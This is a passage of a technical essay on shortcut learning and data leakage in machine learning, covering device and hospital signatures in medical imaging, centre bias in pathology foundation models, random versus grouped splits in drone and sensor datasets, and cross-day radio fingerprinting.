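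The bias was already visible at a correlation of 0.25, which corresponds to a 30-to-18 split within each group of 48. With only 16 people per combination, the confidence intervals at the two ends of that row overlap (0.73 to 0.96 and 0.39 to 0.79). But the networks trained at +0.25 showed nearly the reverse pattern, rising from 0.58 to 0.87, which makes chance a less likely explanation. Bender and colleagues warn that such correlations may arise when one site treats more sick people than another, or by chance in a small dataset.

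Using the instrument at this point is statistically sound. At φ = −0.25, 62.5% of the people recorded with instrument 2 are sick, so knowing the instrument changes the odds of disease from 1:1 to 5:3. At −0.5 the odds are 3:1, and at −1 they are infinite. Even an optimal classifier would have used this information, since the images left considerable doubt about the disease. The experiment shows that the networks relied on the instrument more as it became more informative, but not that they relied on it more than an optimal classifier would, a comparison Hermann and colleagues made with their artificial features.

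When the networks had trained at φ = −0.5, the share of healthy people they classified correctly was 50 percentage points lower on instrument 2 than on instrument 1, so a healthy person examined with instrument 2 was much more likely to get a false alarm. The share of sick people they detected was 31 points lower on instrument 1 than on instrument 2, so a sick person examined with instrument 1 was more likely to go undetected.

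The researchers also computed heat maps of the image regions that most influenced the predictions. After training at φ = 0, these regions were mainly in the tissue at the centre. With stronger correlations, regions above the skin became more important, although they contain no information about the disease. At φ = −1, the heat maps showed an arc typical of parasitic noise, some of which had evidently survived the corrections.

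The study reports similar results for a transformer, a network of a different design. However, many rows of the transformer's AUROC table in the supplement are identical to those in the first design's table, including the confidence intervals, so those figures do not count as independent confirmation.

### Detectability and utility

Bender and colleagues explain their results with two terms from earlier work by Pavlak, Drenkow and colleagues. Detectability is how well a network can identify the device from the data. Utility is how much the device helps to predict the label in the training data. A device signature becomes a shortcut only if it has both. The signal corrections were meant to lower detectability, but the networks could still identify the instrument. Setting φ to 0 removed the utility, and the networks became fair even though the signature was still there.

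The pair resembles availability and predictivity, but detectability differs from availability. A detectability test trains a network only to identify the device, so it shows what the network can extract when that is its sole task. Availability concerns which features a network tends to use when several would reduce the loss. The difficulty of the real task also matters. In this study the instrument was easy to recognise, while the AUROC for the disease was only about 0.77. Bender and colleagues expect the same correlation to do less harm where the signature is subtler or the diagnosis easier.

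A network can still encode the instrument's signature when the signature doesn't help predict the label. In the networks trained at φ = 0, the early and middle layers still clearly depended on the instrument, and health status became more prominent only in the deeper layers. This dependence had no substantial effect on the predictions, but it could matter if somebody reused those layers for another task with data in which the instrument is correlated with the label.

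Instrument 2 in the disease experiment was a newer version of instrument 1, with the CE mark (the European conformity label), better shielding against parasitic noise, a different sensor coating and a more transparent membrane. Some of what the networks recognised may therefore be typical of the version rather than the individual instrument. Bender and colleagues recommend repeating the experiment with instruments of exactly the same version. The study supports a warning about pooling data from instruments sold under one model name, but it does not show how strong the effect would be between two units from the same production run.

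A study with only one instrument can have the same problem if it enrols one group after the other. Suppose a clinic records all its patients from January to March and all its healthy volunteers from April to June. If a sensor breaks at the end of March, every volunteer's image will have a streak that no patient's image has. Software updates, maintenance and slow changes in the membrane can have similar effects. Enrolling both groups in parallel prevents these changes from correlating with the diagnosis.

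### Whole hospitals as sources of a signature

Earlier studies of X-rays compared hospitals rather than individual instruments. In 2018, Zech and colleagues described the pneumonia network that recognised hospitals by a metal token. In 2021, DeGrave and colleagues reported that networks trained to detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays also relied on shortcuts and did worse on images from other hospitals. Hospitals differ in their patients, equipment and image processing, so any of these could explain a fall in accuracy at a new hospital. The photoacoustic experiment changed only which people were in the training set, so its results are easier to attribute to the pairing of instrument and disease.

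Pathology images are microscope scans of tissue that a laboratory has cut into thin slices and stained with dyes. Cutting, staining and scanning all vary between laboratories, and this variation leaves signatures in the images. Howard, Dolezal and colleagues (2021) drew attention to these signatures in *The impact of site-specific digital histology signatures on deep learning model accuracy*. *Biased data, biased AI* (2023) measured them in 8,579 slides from The Cancer Genome Atlas (TCGA), a public collection with contributions from more than 140 institutions. Features from a network trained on non-medical pictures identified the institution with 70% accuracy. Features from a network of the same design, trained to classify cancer types on TCGA images, did so with over 86% accuracy. Training on the medical task therefore made the institution easier to identify, perhaps because some institutions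 contributed mostly certain cancers.

The same problem could affect the pathology foundation models that have since become common. A foundation model is a large network trained on very many images, usually without labels. It turns each image into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and other researchers train small classifiers on the embeddings for their own tasks. If the embeddings contain information about which medical centre an image came from, all of these classifiers can use it.

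de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025), in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, tested ten such models on 2,000 image patches, which covered five cancer types and came from five centres. They trained one simple classifier on the embeddings to predict the cancer type and another to predict the centre. Accuracy was 69% to 83% for the cancer type and 93% to 99% for the centre. Single patches may not always contain enough information to determine the cancer type, so the comparison is a little unfair to biology, but the figures for the centre are striking in their own right.

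For each patch, they also found the 50 patches with the nearest embeddings and counted how many shared its cancer type and how many shared its centre. Their robustness index is the first total divided by the second. Only Virchow2 scored above 1, at 1.2, and Phikon-v2 scored lowest, at 0.74.

De Jong and colleagues next tested a classifier that gives each patch the most common label among its nearest neighbours. When it was wrong, they examined the neighbours that had caused the error. They did this only for breast and colon cancer, for which they had patches from all five centres, so by chance a fifth of these neighbours should have come from the patch's own centre. For Phikon-v2, over 95% of the closest ones did. Since all five centres had supplied both cancers, knowing the centre was little help in telling the two apart. Even without offering a shortcut, the centre's signature caused errors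 as a nuisance variable, because it dominated the distances on which the classifier depends.

Differences between laboratories are real, so one can argue that an embedding should contain information about the centre, which a later classifier can learn to ignore. De Jong and colleagues reply that this information probably overlaps with medical information in the embedding, so removing one would damage the other. Patients also differ between centres, which ties the centre to medically relevant properties. Several studies in 2026 examined whether later classifiers do ignore the centre.

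BIFOLD, a research institute in Berlin, developed the PathoROB benchmark with the company Aignostics and other partners. The benchmark contains about 100,000 image patches from 34 centres. BIFOLD reported in June 2026 that, across 20 foundation models, a classifier could identify the hospital from the embedding with 88% to 98% accuracy. In one case, a classifier that had learned to associate a hospital with healthy tissue confidently labelled a clearly malignant patch from that hospital as normal. Larger models trained on more varied data did better, as did models trained on both images and text. Aignostics sells pathology models and uses PathoROB scores to promote one of them, which is a reason to look for results from other groups.

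*A distributional robustness margin for pathology foundation models* (Grisi, van der Laak and Litjens, 2026) reports how accurately 20 models that work on patches could be used to identify the centre an image came from and whether the tissue was cancerous. On Camelyon, a collection of 20,400 patches of normal and cancerous tissue, the balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies for each class) was 0.91 to 1.00 for the centre and 0.93 to 0.99 for the tissue. A network trained only on everyday photographs also reached 0.91 for the centre, so a network doesn't need training on tissue to pick up the signature.

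Because nearly all the models contained both kinds of information, Grisi and colleagues measured which had more influence on the embedding. For each patch, they took the average distance d₁ to the five nearest patches with the same tissue class from other centres, and the average distance d₂ to the five nearest patches with a different class from the same centre. The margin is

(d₂ − d₁)/(d₂ + d₁).

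The margin is positive if tissue outweighs centre. For example, distances of 0.2 and 0.3 give a margin of 0.2, which was the best median on Camelyon. Thirteen of the 20 models had a positive median and seven had a negative one, the lowest being −0.44. Even for Virchow2, one of the two best models, 13% of patches did not have a positive margin. A model can therefore have a good median even though the centre outweighs the tissue in a sizeable minority of patches.

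They then trained simple classifiers on the embeddings and increased the correlation between centre and tissue class, as in the photoacoustic experiment. Models with higher median margins lost less accuracy. On three benchmarks, the rank correlation between margin and robustness was 0.88 to 0.93 when the test patches came from centres in the training data, and 0.64 to 0.85 for new centres, where other differences also affect accuracy. So even when the centre can be detected from every model's embeddings, the models can differ considerably in how easily a later classifier comes to rely on it. Developers can also influence this. In *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026), further training raised a similar robustness index for every model.

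Pathologists diagnose from whole slides, which contain thousands of patches, and combining many patches might average out the signature. Carretero, Meseguer and colleagues (2026), in *Do Center Biases Propagate?*, tested this with six foundation models and four tasks on skin, breast and lung cancer. For each task, they used slides from two centres and raised the correlation between centre and diagnosis in the training data from 0 to 1 in five steps. They kept the training set the same size and the correlation in the test set at 0. Accuracy fell as the training correlation rose for all models and tasks, but by very different amounts.

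Carretero and colleagues report each result as the average balanced accuracy over the range of correlations. With the better of two methods for combining patches, CONCH reached 85% across the four tasks and KEEP 76%, while the other four models scored between 67% and 72%. CONCH and KEEP are the two models trained on images and text together, which agrees with the PathoROB result. But the average reflects both accuracy on unbiased data and resistance to the shortcut, so a low value can also mean that the model performs poorly even on unbiased data. Grisi and colleagues also found centre signatures in models that produce one embedding for a whole slide. On 1,000 prostate biopsies from two centres, they could identify the centre almost perfectly from the embeddings of all four models they tried, and only one model had a positive median margin.

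*Impact of tissue staining and scanner variation* varied the staining and scanning of soft tissue tumour slides under controlled conditions and found that several foundation models performed encouragingly well, particularly when the training data included a few slides with different stains. One of these models was Virchow, from which de Jong and colleagues could recover the centre with 93% accuracy. Both findings can be right, because a classifier may give the same diagnosis under different stains if the stain was unrelated to the diagnosis during training. The same type of classifier could still use the stain as a shortcut if every cancerous training slide came from one laboratory.

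## Why does a random split hide the shortcut?

Suppose the engineer starts again with 20 pumps, ten worn and ten intact. She records them with the same sensor, in random order over two days, so neither the sensor's hum nor the date predicts wear. She cuts each recording into 100 one-second clips, shuffles the 2,000 clips, and uses 80% for training and 20% for testing.

On average, each recording contributes 80 clips to the training set and 20 to the test set. The chance that any of the 20 recordings ends up entirely in one set is less than one in 100 million. So for practically every test clip, the network has trained on dozens of other clips from the same recording, all with the same label.

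Each recording also has its own trace, which may come from the exact spot under the tape, the echo in that corner of the hall or a fan running nearby. The traces have nothing to do with wear, but in the collected data each one belongs to one pump and therefore to one label. A simple program could exploit this by copying the label of the training clip most similar to each test clip. If the traces are distinct enough, the most similar clip nearly always comes from the same recording, and the program scores close to 100%. It would score this high even if the rattle were so faint that the best possible rule got only 70% of clips from new pumps right.

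The program loses this advantage on a twenty-first pump, because no training clip has that pump's trace. The most similar clip comes from another pump, which is about as likely to be worn as intact, so the program is right about half the time. A network that had also learned to use the rattle as well as possible would be right 70% of the time. The inflation gap is therefore between 30 and 50 points.

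In the original pump data, one hum marked a whole class. Here there are 20 separate cues, and none of them correlates with wear among pumps in general. This problem arises whenever each recording has a single label and its clips appear in both the training and test sets. Balancing the instruments between the classes, which made the photoacoustic networks fair, does not prevent it.

### A model with a known best answer

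In real data, nobody knows how well the best possible rule would do on new recordings, so Shulman (2026) begins *How Much Do RF Drone Benchmarks Overstate?* with artificial data, for which this can be calculated. The paper is about identifying drones from the radio signals between the aircraft and its operator. Two segments of one flight share a radio channel and background Wi-Fi and Bluetooth signals, which mark them as coming from the same recording.

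In the model there are two classes, with R recordings of each. Every segment is a list of d numbers,

x = m + ν + ε,

where m depends only on the class, ν is the trace of the recording, and ε is random noise that differs from segment to segment. The class affects only the first number, whose average is −Δ/2 in one class and +Δ/2 in the other. The trace affects only the remaining d − 1 numbers. It is drawn at random for each recording with a standard deviation of λ, regardless of the class. The noise affects all d numbers and has a standard deviation of σ.

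On a new recording, the trace contains no information about the class, so the best possible rule looks only at the first number and checks whether it is positive. Its accuracy, called the Bayes accuracy, is

B = Φ(Δ/2σ),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. If the class averages are 0.77 standard deviations apart, B is about 0.65.

Now suppose that a classifier can tell from the trace which recording a segment belongs to, and has memorised the label of each recording. Its score under a random split is then about 1. Under a split grouped by recording, its expected score G cannot exceed B. The inflation gap is

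1 − G = (1 − B) + (B − G).

If the classifier also learned the core feature perfectly, G equals B and the gap is 1 − B, which is the result Shulman derives. The harder the real task, the more the accuracy can be inflated. If the classifier learned the core feature less well than it could have, the lost accuracy, B − G, adds to the gap. For a classifier that memorises, 1 − B is therefore the smallest gap to expect on average.

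### When can a classifier memorise the recordings?

The derivation assumes that the classifier can memorise which recording has which label. A theorem usually credited to Thomas Cover gives the conditions under which a linear classifier can do this. Cover's *Classification and Generalization Capabilities of Linear Threshold Units* (1964) lists several people who had already proved the result using variants of a proof by Schläfli.

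Take N points in p dimensions and give each of them one of two labels. This can be done in 2ᴺ ways. A labelling is linearly separable if a hyperplane (a line in two dimensions, a plane in three) has all the points with one label on one side and all the others on the other side. If the hyperplane has to pass through the origin, and any p or fewer of the points are linearly independent, the number of separable labellings is

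C(N, p) = 2 · Σ (N − 1 choose k), summed over k = 0, 1, …, p − 1.

The proof adds one point at a time, as Orhan (2014), in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*, explains. Every separable labelling of the old points can be extended by giving the new point whichever label its side of the hyperplane dictates. If some separating hyperplane passes exactly through the new point, a tiny shift in either direction makes both labels possible. Requiring the hyperplane to pass through a given point takes away one dimension, so there are C(N, p − 1) labellings of this kind, and

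C(N + 1, p) = C(N, p) + C(N, p − 1).

For three points in a plane, 6 of the 8 labellings are separable. With a fourth point, 6 + 2 = 8 of the 16 labellings are separable.

The share of labellings that are separable, C(N, p)/2ᴺ, equals the probability of getting at most p − 1 heads in N − 1 tosses of a fair coin. If N is no larger than p, this probability is 1, and the classifier can memorise any labels. If N is 2p, it is one half, as for the four points in the plane. This is why Cover puts the capacity of a linear classifier at two random patterns per adjustable weight.

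In the drone model, the points are the traces of the N = 2R recordings, R from each of the two classes, in p = d − 1 dimensions. Shulman's abstract gives the condition for memorisation as 2R being at most about d. This is consistent with Cover's capacity of 2d points because the two conditions refer to different places on the same curve. A separating hyperplane certainly exists for up to about d recordings in total, and it exists for half of all labellings at about 2d in total, or about d per class. With d = 20, memorisation is certain up to 9 recordings per class and has even odds at 19.

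Shulman writes that separability collapses beyond the first of these points. In 19 dimensions, the formula gives a gentler decline, to 0.86 at 16 recordings per class, with the steep drop at around 19 recordings per class.

For a near-perfect score, a hyperplane must exist and the segments of each recording must lie close together compared with their distance from it, or noise will push some of them to the wrong side. Shulman therefore assumes that the trace is much stronger than the noise.

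Cover's report also explains why memorised labels are useless for a new recording. He calls a new point ambiguous if hyperplanes that separate the training points can give it either label. With 16 recordings in 19 dimensions, every new recording is ambiguous, because 17 points are still few enough for a hyperplane to separate them under any labelling.

A neural network can memorise far more patterns than a single hyperplane can. Kowalczyk (1993), in *Counting Function Theorem for Multi-Layer Networks*, extended the count to networks of threshold units and found that the capacity can again reach two patterns per weight. At that capacity, a network with 20 inputs and 100 hidden units could memorise up to 4,000 recordings.

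### The synthetic experiment

Shulman generated data from the model with d = 20, 50 segments per recording, a noise level of σ = 1 and a Bayes accuracy of about 0.65, and used a random forest, a set of decision trees that vote, as the classifier. With 8 recordings per class, the balanced accuracy averaged over 10 random datasets varied with the strength of the trace as follows.

| Strength of trace (λ) | Random split | Grouped split | Gap |
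|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.628 | 0.617 | 0.011 |
| 0.5 | 0.735 | 0.600 | 0.135 |
| 1 | 0.903 | 0.566 | 0.337 |
| 2 | 0.995 | 0.515 | 0.480 |
| 8 | 1.000 | 0.492 | 0.508 |

Without a trace, the two splits give the same accuracy. Even when the trace is only as strong as the noise, the random split gives 90% accuracy, although no rule can be right on more than about 65% of segments from new recordings.

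The core feature was equally informative in every row, yet the score under the grouped split fell to chance. A strong trace therefore inflated the score under the random split and also kept the forest from learning the rule that would have worked. The largest gap between the two scores was about 0.5. The formula 1 − B predicts 0.35 of this, and the other 0.15 comes from the forest's failure to learn the core feature. The gap is thus larger than 1 − B, whereas Shulman describes it as roughly 1 − B minus a residual.

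Logistic regression, a linear classifier, kept a little more of the core feature and scored 0.571 under the grouped split at λ = 8. That score has an uncertainty of about 0.1, so it is hard to distinguish from chance.

Shulman also varied the number of recordings, with the strength of the trace fixed at 2. In the following table, the second column comes from Cover's formula with p = 19, and the other two are the random forest's measured scores.

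| Recordings per class | Share of labellings a hyperplane can separate | Random split | Grouped split |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.999 | 0.495 |
| 8 | 1 | 0.995 | 0.515 |
| 16 | 0.86 | 0.985 | 0.502 |
| 32 | under 0.001 | 0.972 | 0.543 |

With 32 recordings per class, a hyperplane has almost no chance of separating the traces, but the forest still scored 97%. Shulman explains that a nonlinear classifier can memorise recordings that no hyperplane separates, so the linear condition is only a conservative guide to where the danger begins. Cover's theorem applies to the linear classifier, but the paper's tables don't give a random-split score for it, so the experiment is a weak test of Cover's threshold. More recordings made the grouped score more dependable, as its 95% confidence interval shrank from ±0.13 with 2 recordings per class to ±0.03 with 32.

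### Eight recordings of two drones

For a test on real signals, Shulman used DroneRF, which *Robust Low-Cost Drone Detection and Classification Using Convolutional Neural Networks* (2024) describes as one of the first openly available datasets of drone radio signals. According to Shulman, published accuracies on such data often exceed 95%. Two receivers recorded the lower and upper halves of the frequency band at the same time. If each simultaneous pair counts as one recording, DroneRF contains four recordings of the AR drone, four of the Bebop, one of the Phantom and one of the background without a drone.

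This left telling the AR from the Bebop as the only identification task for which a grouped split was possible. Shulman held out one recording at a time, trained on the other seven, and pooled the predictions for all eight. Each class's F1 score combines the share of its segments that the classifier finds with the share of predictions for that class that are right, and macro-F1 is the average of these scores over the classes. Guessing at random between two equally common classes gives a macro-F1 of about 0.5. The classifier scored 0.742 under a random split and 0.455 when whole recordings were held out.

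The fall is large, but it comes from only eight recordings. Shulman gives a 95% confidence interval of 0.439 to 0.470 for the lower score, calculated by resampling individual predictions. This interval is probably much too narrow, because predictions for segments of the same recording tend to be right or wrong together. Holding out one recording at a time may also push the score below chance. When an AR recording is held out, the training set contains three AR recordings and four Bebop recordings, so a classifier that has learned nothing useful will lean towards Bebop, which is the wrong answer.

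The random-split score also fits the theory less well than the paper claims. With eight recordings and about 20 features, memorisation is certain under Cover's formula, so the score should have been close to 1 instead of 0.74. Shulman attributes the difference to the nonlinear forest, but nonlinearity should make memorisation easier. A more likely reason is that the theory requires traces much stronger than the variation within each recording, and the traces in these features were not that strong. We also can't infer from this result how far the published scores above 95% would fall, because they came from other classifiers.

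To find out which overlap caused the inflation, Shulman tightened the grouping in three steps.

| What stays on one side of the split | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|
| Nothing (segments divided at random) | 0.739 |
| All segments of one file, with the two band halves as separate files | 0.527 |
| Both band halves of one flight | 0.524 |

Nearly all of the fall occurred when the segments of a file stayed together. Also keeping the two receivers' simultaneous recordings together made a difference of only 0.003, so the inflation came almost entirely from segments of the same file. The comparison doesn't identify what the forest recognised within a file, which could be the radio channel, the interference or something about the individual drone. Shulman also notes that the attribution rests on the known structure of the dataset, not on an intervention that changed one of these factors.

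The last row uses the same grouping as the main experiment, so it should match that experiment's 0.455. It is 0.07 higher, and the paper does not explain why. Both values are close to chance, so the conclusion still holds, but the difference gives an idea of how unstable scores from eight recordings are.

Detection, the task of deciding whether a drone is present, hardly changed, with an AUROC of 0.985 under the random split and 0.978 under the partly grouped one. Detection may still have the same problem, because there was only one background recording and its segments had to appear in both training and testing. Another widely used dataset of drone signals is already cut into segments and doesn't record which recording each came from, so nobody can check scores on it with a grouped split.

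### How common is the fault?

The journal version of Kapoor and Narayanan's survey, *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science* (2023), lists 294 papers affected by leakage, fewer than the 329 in the preprint. Kapoor and Narayanan collected 22 reviews in which researchers had documented errors in their own discipline, and did not re-examine the papers themselves.

They regard the number as a lower bound because fields use different names for the same mistake and most of the reviewers read only the papers, not the code. The survey can't show how common such errors are in science as a whole, because it includes only fields where someone had looked for them and found them.

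The leakage in the 294 papers goes well beyond random splits. The taxonomy has eight types, four of which involve poor separation of training and test data: having no test set, preprocessing all the data together, selecting features on all the data, and leaving duplicates in both sets. A fifth is using illegitimate features, such as a drug for high blood pressure as a predictor of high blood pressure. In the other three, the test data do not match the claim because they predate the training data, depend on them, or come from a biased sample. The pump clips and the drone segments are cases of test data that depend on training data.

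*bioLeak* (Korkmaz, 2026), which describes software for detecting leakage, cites a 2024 study by Rosenblatt and colleagues in which repeated scans of the same people substantially inflated prediction performance from brain images. Van de Mortel and van Wingen (2025) reported that practices that allow leakage were common enough in psychiatric imaging to affect the conclusions of meta-analyses.

*The need to approximate the use-case in clinical machine learning* (Saeb, Lonini and colleagues, 2017) reviewed 62 studies that used wearable sensors or smartphones to predict clinical outcomes. Of these, 28 split the data by record, dividing one person's data between training and testing, and 34 split it by person. Among the 47 studies for which an error figure was available, the median error was 5.6% for those that split by record and 13% for those that split by person. The studies dealt with different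 diseases and devices, so the split may not account for the whole difference. Both groups were cited about equally often, with medians of 9 and 10.5 citations per paper.

### Splitting by record or by person

A record in these studies is a short stretch of sensor data, and each person contributes many. Saeb and colleagues illustrate the problem with a test for Parkinson's disease based on walking speed. Two healthy people walk at 1.0 and 0.4 metres per second, and two patients at 0.6 and 0.2. A classifier using speed alone would be right about half the time on people it has not seen. But suppose each person contributes ten records, and one of the ten is held out at random for testing. From the other nine, the classifier learns that the person who walks at 0.4 metres per second is healthy. It is then right every time because it recognises the person, which is easier than diagnosing the disease.

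Saeb and colleagues measured the effect on real data, using 10,299 smartphone records from 30 people who sat, stood, lay down, walked and climbed up and down stairs. They trained a random forest to identify the activity. When they split the data by record, the error was about 2%, however many people the data included. When they split it by person, the error was 27% with data from only two people and about 7% with all 30.

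This experiment differs from the walking-speed example because everybody performed all six activities, so recognising the person does not reveal the activity. The forest probably benefited from having seen how each person climbs stairs. That is real knowledge about the task, and a phone could use it after its owner had trained it for a few minutes. The 2% is misleading only as an estimate for people whose data the classifier has never seen.

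They also simulated a clinical study in which they could calculate the true error on new people. Splitting by person gave an estimate close to this error, while splitting by record gave a much lower one. The difference shrank as the number of people grew, because each person became harder to recognise.

*Using and understanding cross-validation strategies. Perspectives on Saeb et al* (Little, Varoquaux and colleagues, 2017) presents the views of two reviewers who disagreed about parts of the paper, along with a response from Saeb and colleagues. One reviewer, Max Little, argued that splitting by person doesn't solve the problem and can create a new one. In his model, each person's records form a cluster but vary independently within it. In clinical data he examined, the average correlation between successive records of the same person was only 0.06. He concluded that a random split leaves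 the training and test records independent, as the theory requires. Holding out a person, he argued, removes a whole cluster from the training data, so the training and test sets no longer have the same distribution. In his view, no classifier could do well under these conditions, and the higher error might only mean that it had too little to learn from.

Shulman's synthetic data have almost exactly this structure. Once the trace of a recording is fixed, its segments vary independently. Even so, a classifier scored nearly 1 under the random split while performing at chance on new recordings. Independence within a recording doesn't prevent this, because the training and test segments still share the trace. A clinic also faces the mismatch between training and test data that Little describes when a new patient arrives, because that patient's cluster is missing from the training data. For claims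 about new patients, Saeb and colleagues have the better argument, and Gaël Varoquaux, the other reviewer, agreed with them on this point.

Little's other objections still hold. A classifier can score low under a split by person because it learned to recognise people, or because the study included too few people to represent everyone else. Splitting by person also doesn't remove a confound that many people share. If all the healthy volunteers are younger than the patients, a classifier that detects age will do well on new volunteers and patients from the same study. Little feared that everyone would then trust the result because the study had followed the rules. He recommended that researchers try both splits, treat an unexpected difference between the scores as a sign of a confound, and then remove the confound. Shulman also recommends reporting both scores.

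Varoquaux added that changing the split measures the effect of a confound without removing it. He also warned against test sets that contain a single person, because they measure the error poorly, and against pooling their predictions into one statistic. Shulman recommends such pooling in a protocol for drones, because a held-out recording of a single class can't be scored meaningfully on its own. This disagreement is hard to settle with eight recordings, because a larger test set would leave even fewer for training.

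### When is a random split the right test?

Kapoor and Narayanan do not count dependence between training and test data as leakage when the claim is about data with the same dependence. Suppose a biologist has 20 long recordings from a forest and wants to know which seconds contain a bird's call. She labels a random tenth of the seconds by hand and has a network label the rest. She will only ever use the network on these recordings, so she needs to know its accuracy on randomly chosen seconds that she labelled but did not use for training. If recognising each recording's background helps the network find the calls, she benefits. A grouped split would underestimate the network's accuracy on these recordings.

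A model that will be used later on the same people or machines it was trained on should be tested on them, using data from after the training period. For example, a watch that learns its owner's heartbeat should be tested on that owner's later data. Saeb and colleagues recommend this approach for predicting how a patient's condition will develop. A random split would put moments from the same hour in both the training and test sets, but in use the watch never has labelled data from the hour it is classifying.

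A random split is also valid if every sample comes from a different source and the model will be used on sources of the same kind. With one record per person, splitting by record is the same as splitting by person. If the engineer had taken one clip from each of 2,000 pumps, chosen at random from those she wants to monitor, she could have shuffled the clips safely.

Examples with different file names can still come from the same source. *Refnd* (Lavertu, Côté and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem for peptides, short chains of amino acids that often descend from a common ancestor or come from systematic changes to one successful design. Related peptides tend to have similar properties, so a model can predict a family's average without learning how the sequence determines the property. The dataset doesn't label the families, so researchers have to infer them from sequence similarity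 before they can tell whether a random split is safe.

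## What happens when a radio fingerprint is tested on another day?

Researchers who study radio fingerprinting usually know when they recorded each transmitter, so they can train a model on one day's recordings and test it on another's. A good fingerprint should pass this test because the core feature, the transmitter's hardware, is the same on both days.

### What the receiver records

A radio sends data by varying a wave with a fixed carrier frequency f₀. The wave has the form

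I · cos(2πf₀t) + Q · sin(2πf₀t),

so two numbers describe it at any moment, the in-phase component I and the quadrature component Q. The receiver measures this pair up to millions of times per second, and engineers call the results I/Q samples. In a very simple scheme, binary phase-shift keying, the transmitter sends I = 1 for a one and I = −1 for a zero, and Q is always 0. On a plane with I and Q as its axes, an ideal transmitter would produce only two points.

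Real transmitters produce two clouds of points, whose shape depends on the hardware. The circuit may amplify Q slightly more than I (I/Q imbalance), the oscillator that generates the carrier may jitter (phase noise), and the amplifier may distort strong signals more than weak ones. Abdul Razak, Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential RF Fingerprinting for AIS*, write the received signal as

r(t) = (h ∗ g[s])(t) + n(t),

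where s is the ideal waveform of the message, g the distortion by the transmitter's hardware, h the radio channel and n the receiver's noise. The symbol ∗ means that the channel adds up delayed copies of the signal, one for each path the wave takes. Fingerprinting assumes that g stays the same for one transmitter and differs between transmitters, while everything else varies. A network that has learned the task therefore relies on g.

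The channel usually changes the signal much more than g does. Suppose a wave reaches the receiver both directly and as an echo off a wall, and the echo has half the amplitude of the direct wave. The combined amplitude is 1.5 times that of the direct wave at frequencies where the two arrive in step, and 0.5 times where they arrive out of step. This pattern depends on the lengths of the paths, so moving the antenna a few centimetres changes it. A transmitter whose Q component is, say, 2% too strong changes the signal far less than this threefold difference.

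The carrier frequency offset, the difference between the frequencies of the transmitter's and the receiver's oscillators, is another conspicuous cue. *On the Impact of the Hardware Warm-Up Time* (Elmaghbub and Hamdaoui, 2023) studied Wi-Fi devices in which a 40 MHz crystal with a stability of ten parts per million sets the frequency. At the devices' carrier frequency of 2.412 GHz, ten parts per million is about 24 kHz. An offset of this size makes the points rotate around the origin about 24,000 times per second, or about 13 times during one of the devices' packets. The rotation affects every sample in the same way, so a network can detect it even when the samples are noisy. *AirCatch* (2026), a study of detecting hidden Bluetooth trackers, found that each device's offset stayed within its own narrow range.

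The offset comes partly from the transmitter's hardware, so using it isn't obviously wrong. But it also depends on the receiver's oscillator and the temperature, so a network that relies on it may fail when either changes.

If a researcher records each transmitter only once, the channel, the offset and the subtler imperfections all predict the label, but the channel and the offset are easier for a network to learn. *Deep Learning based Cross-Receiver Radio Frequency Fingerprint Identification Under Varying Channels* (2026) therefore describes what a network learns in a static setting as a coupled fingerprint, which combines features of the transmitter, the channel and the receiver.

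### Twenty radios and three kinds of connection

In *Exposing the Fingerprint* (2020), Al-Shawabka, Restuccia and colleagues measured how much accuracy a network loses when tested on another day and tried to find out why. They used 20 software-defined radios, which do much of their signal processing in software. All 20 had the same type of radio circuit board and repeatedly sent the same Wi-Fi frame, so the message content could not identify the sender.

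On each day, the researchers recorded ten transmissions of about 30 seconds from each radio. They cut the recordings into slices of 288 samples and trained a convolutional network to assign each slice to a radio. For the same-day score, they used 70% of a day's slices for training, 20% for validation and 10% for testing. This amounts to a random split, since slices of the same transmission appear in all three sets. The slices also overlapped, so some test slices may have shared samples with training slices. For the cross-day score, they tested the network on slices from a different day.

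They repeated the experiment with different connections between the transmitters and the receiver. The table gives the results for equalised signals, from which the receiver has removed its estimate of the channel. Random guessing would be right 5% of the time.

| Connection | Same day | Another day |
|---|---|---|
| A separate antenna for each radio | near 100% | 5% |
| One antenna shared by all radios | 83.45% | 8.72% |
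| A cable | 87.41% | 29.68% |

With separate antennas on the laboratory ceiling, each radio had its own distance from the receiver and its own echoes. The network could identify every radio by its channel, but on another day it did no better than guessing. The researchers recorded this setup on ten days and tried all 100 combinations of training day and test day. The average accuracy was 14.5%, which is what the network would get by scoring 100% on the ten same-day tests and 5% on the other ninety, so the failure wasn't due to one unusual day.

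Having the radios share one antenna removed the differences in position. The same-day score fell by about 16 points, which suggests that the network had used these differences. But the radios presumably had to take turns, and people moved around the room meanwhile, so each recording could still have had its own channel.

The cable also removed the echoes and the interference. The network now identified radios correctly on another day almost six times as often as it would have by chance. It had probably learned something about individual radios, because 13 were one model and seven another, and a network that could only tell the models apart would have scored 10%, or twice chance. The 8.72% with the shared antenna was lower than that 10%.

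Al-Shawabka and colleagues blame the channel for the losses. This fits the 21-point improvement from the shared antenna to the cable, but it doesn't explain why the network still lost 58 points over the cable, where every radio had practically the same channel on both days. They also tested ten radios in an anechoic chamber, a room that absorbs echoes. According to the paper, they recorded there on only one day, yet it also reports a score for another day, so we can't tell from the chamber results whether the channel caused the losses.

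The results were similar on a much larger collection of Wi-Fi recordings from DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense. With unequalised signals, a 50-layer network scored 44% on the same day and about 1% on another day, which is no better than chance. With equalised signals, it scored 31% on the same day and 17% on another, and a smaller network scored 21% and 23%. The same-day test included 100 devices and the other-day test only 50, which made the second test easier, so the true losses are probably larger. Still, equalisation clearly helped on another day, which it had not done in the laboratory with separate antennas. Al-Shawabka and colleagues suggest that this is because the devices in the DARPA collection had different radio chips, which left more differences to recognise once equalisation had removed the channel's effects.

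### Switching the radios off and on

AlHazbi, Sciancalepore and Oligeri (2023), in *The Day-After-Tomorrow*, looked for a cause other than the channel. They connected six transmitters, one at a time, to a receiver by cable. All seven radios were the same model. In each of 13 runs over three days, they recorded every transmitter for five minutes. After each recording, they switched the transmitter and receiver off and on again.

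They then trained a network on one to 12 of these runs and tested it on a run left out of training. The average accuracy was between 0.3 and 0.6, compared with 0.17 for guessing. More training runs did not improve it. The passage of time can't be the main reason for the low accuracy, because with 12 runs, the training data always included one recorded on the same day, just before or after the test run.

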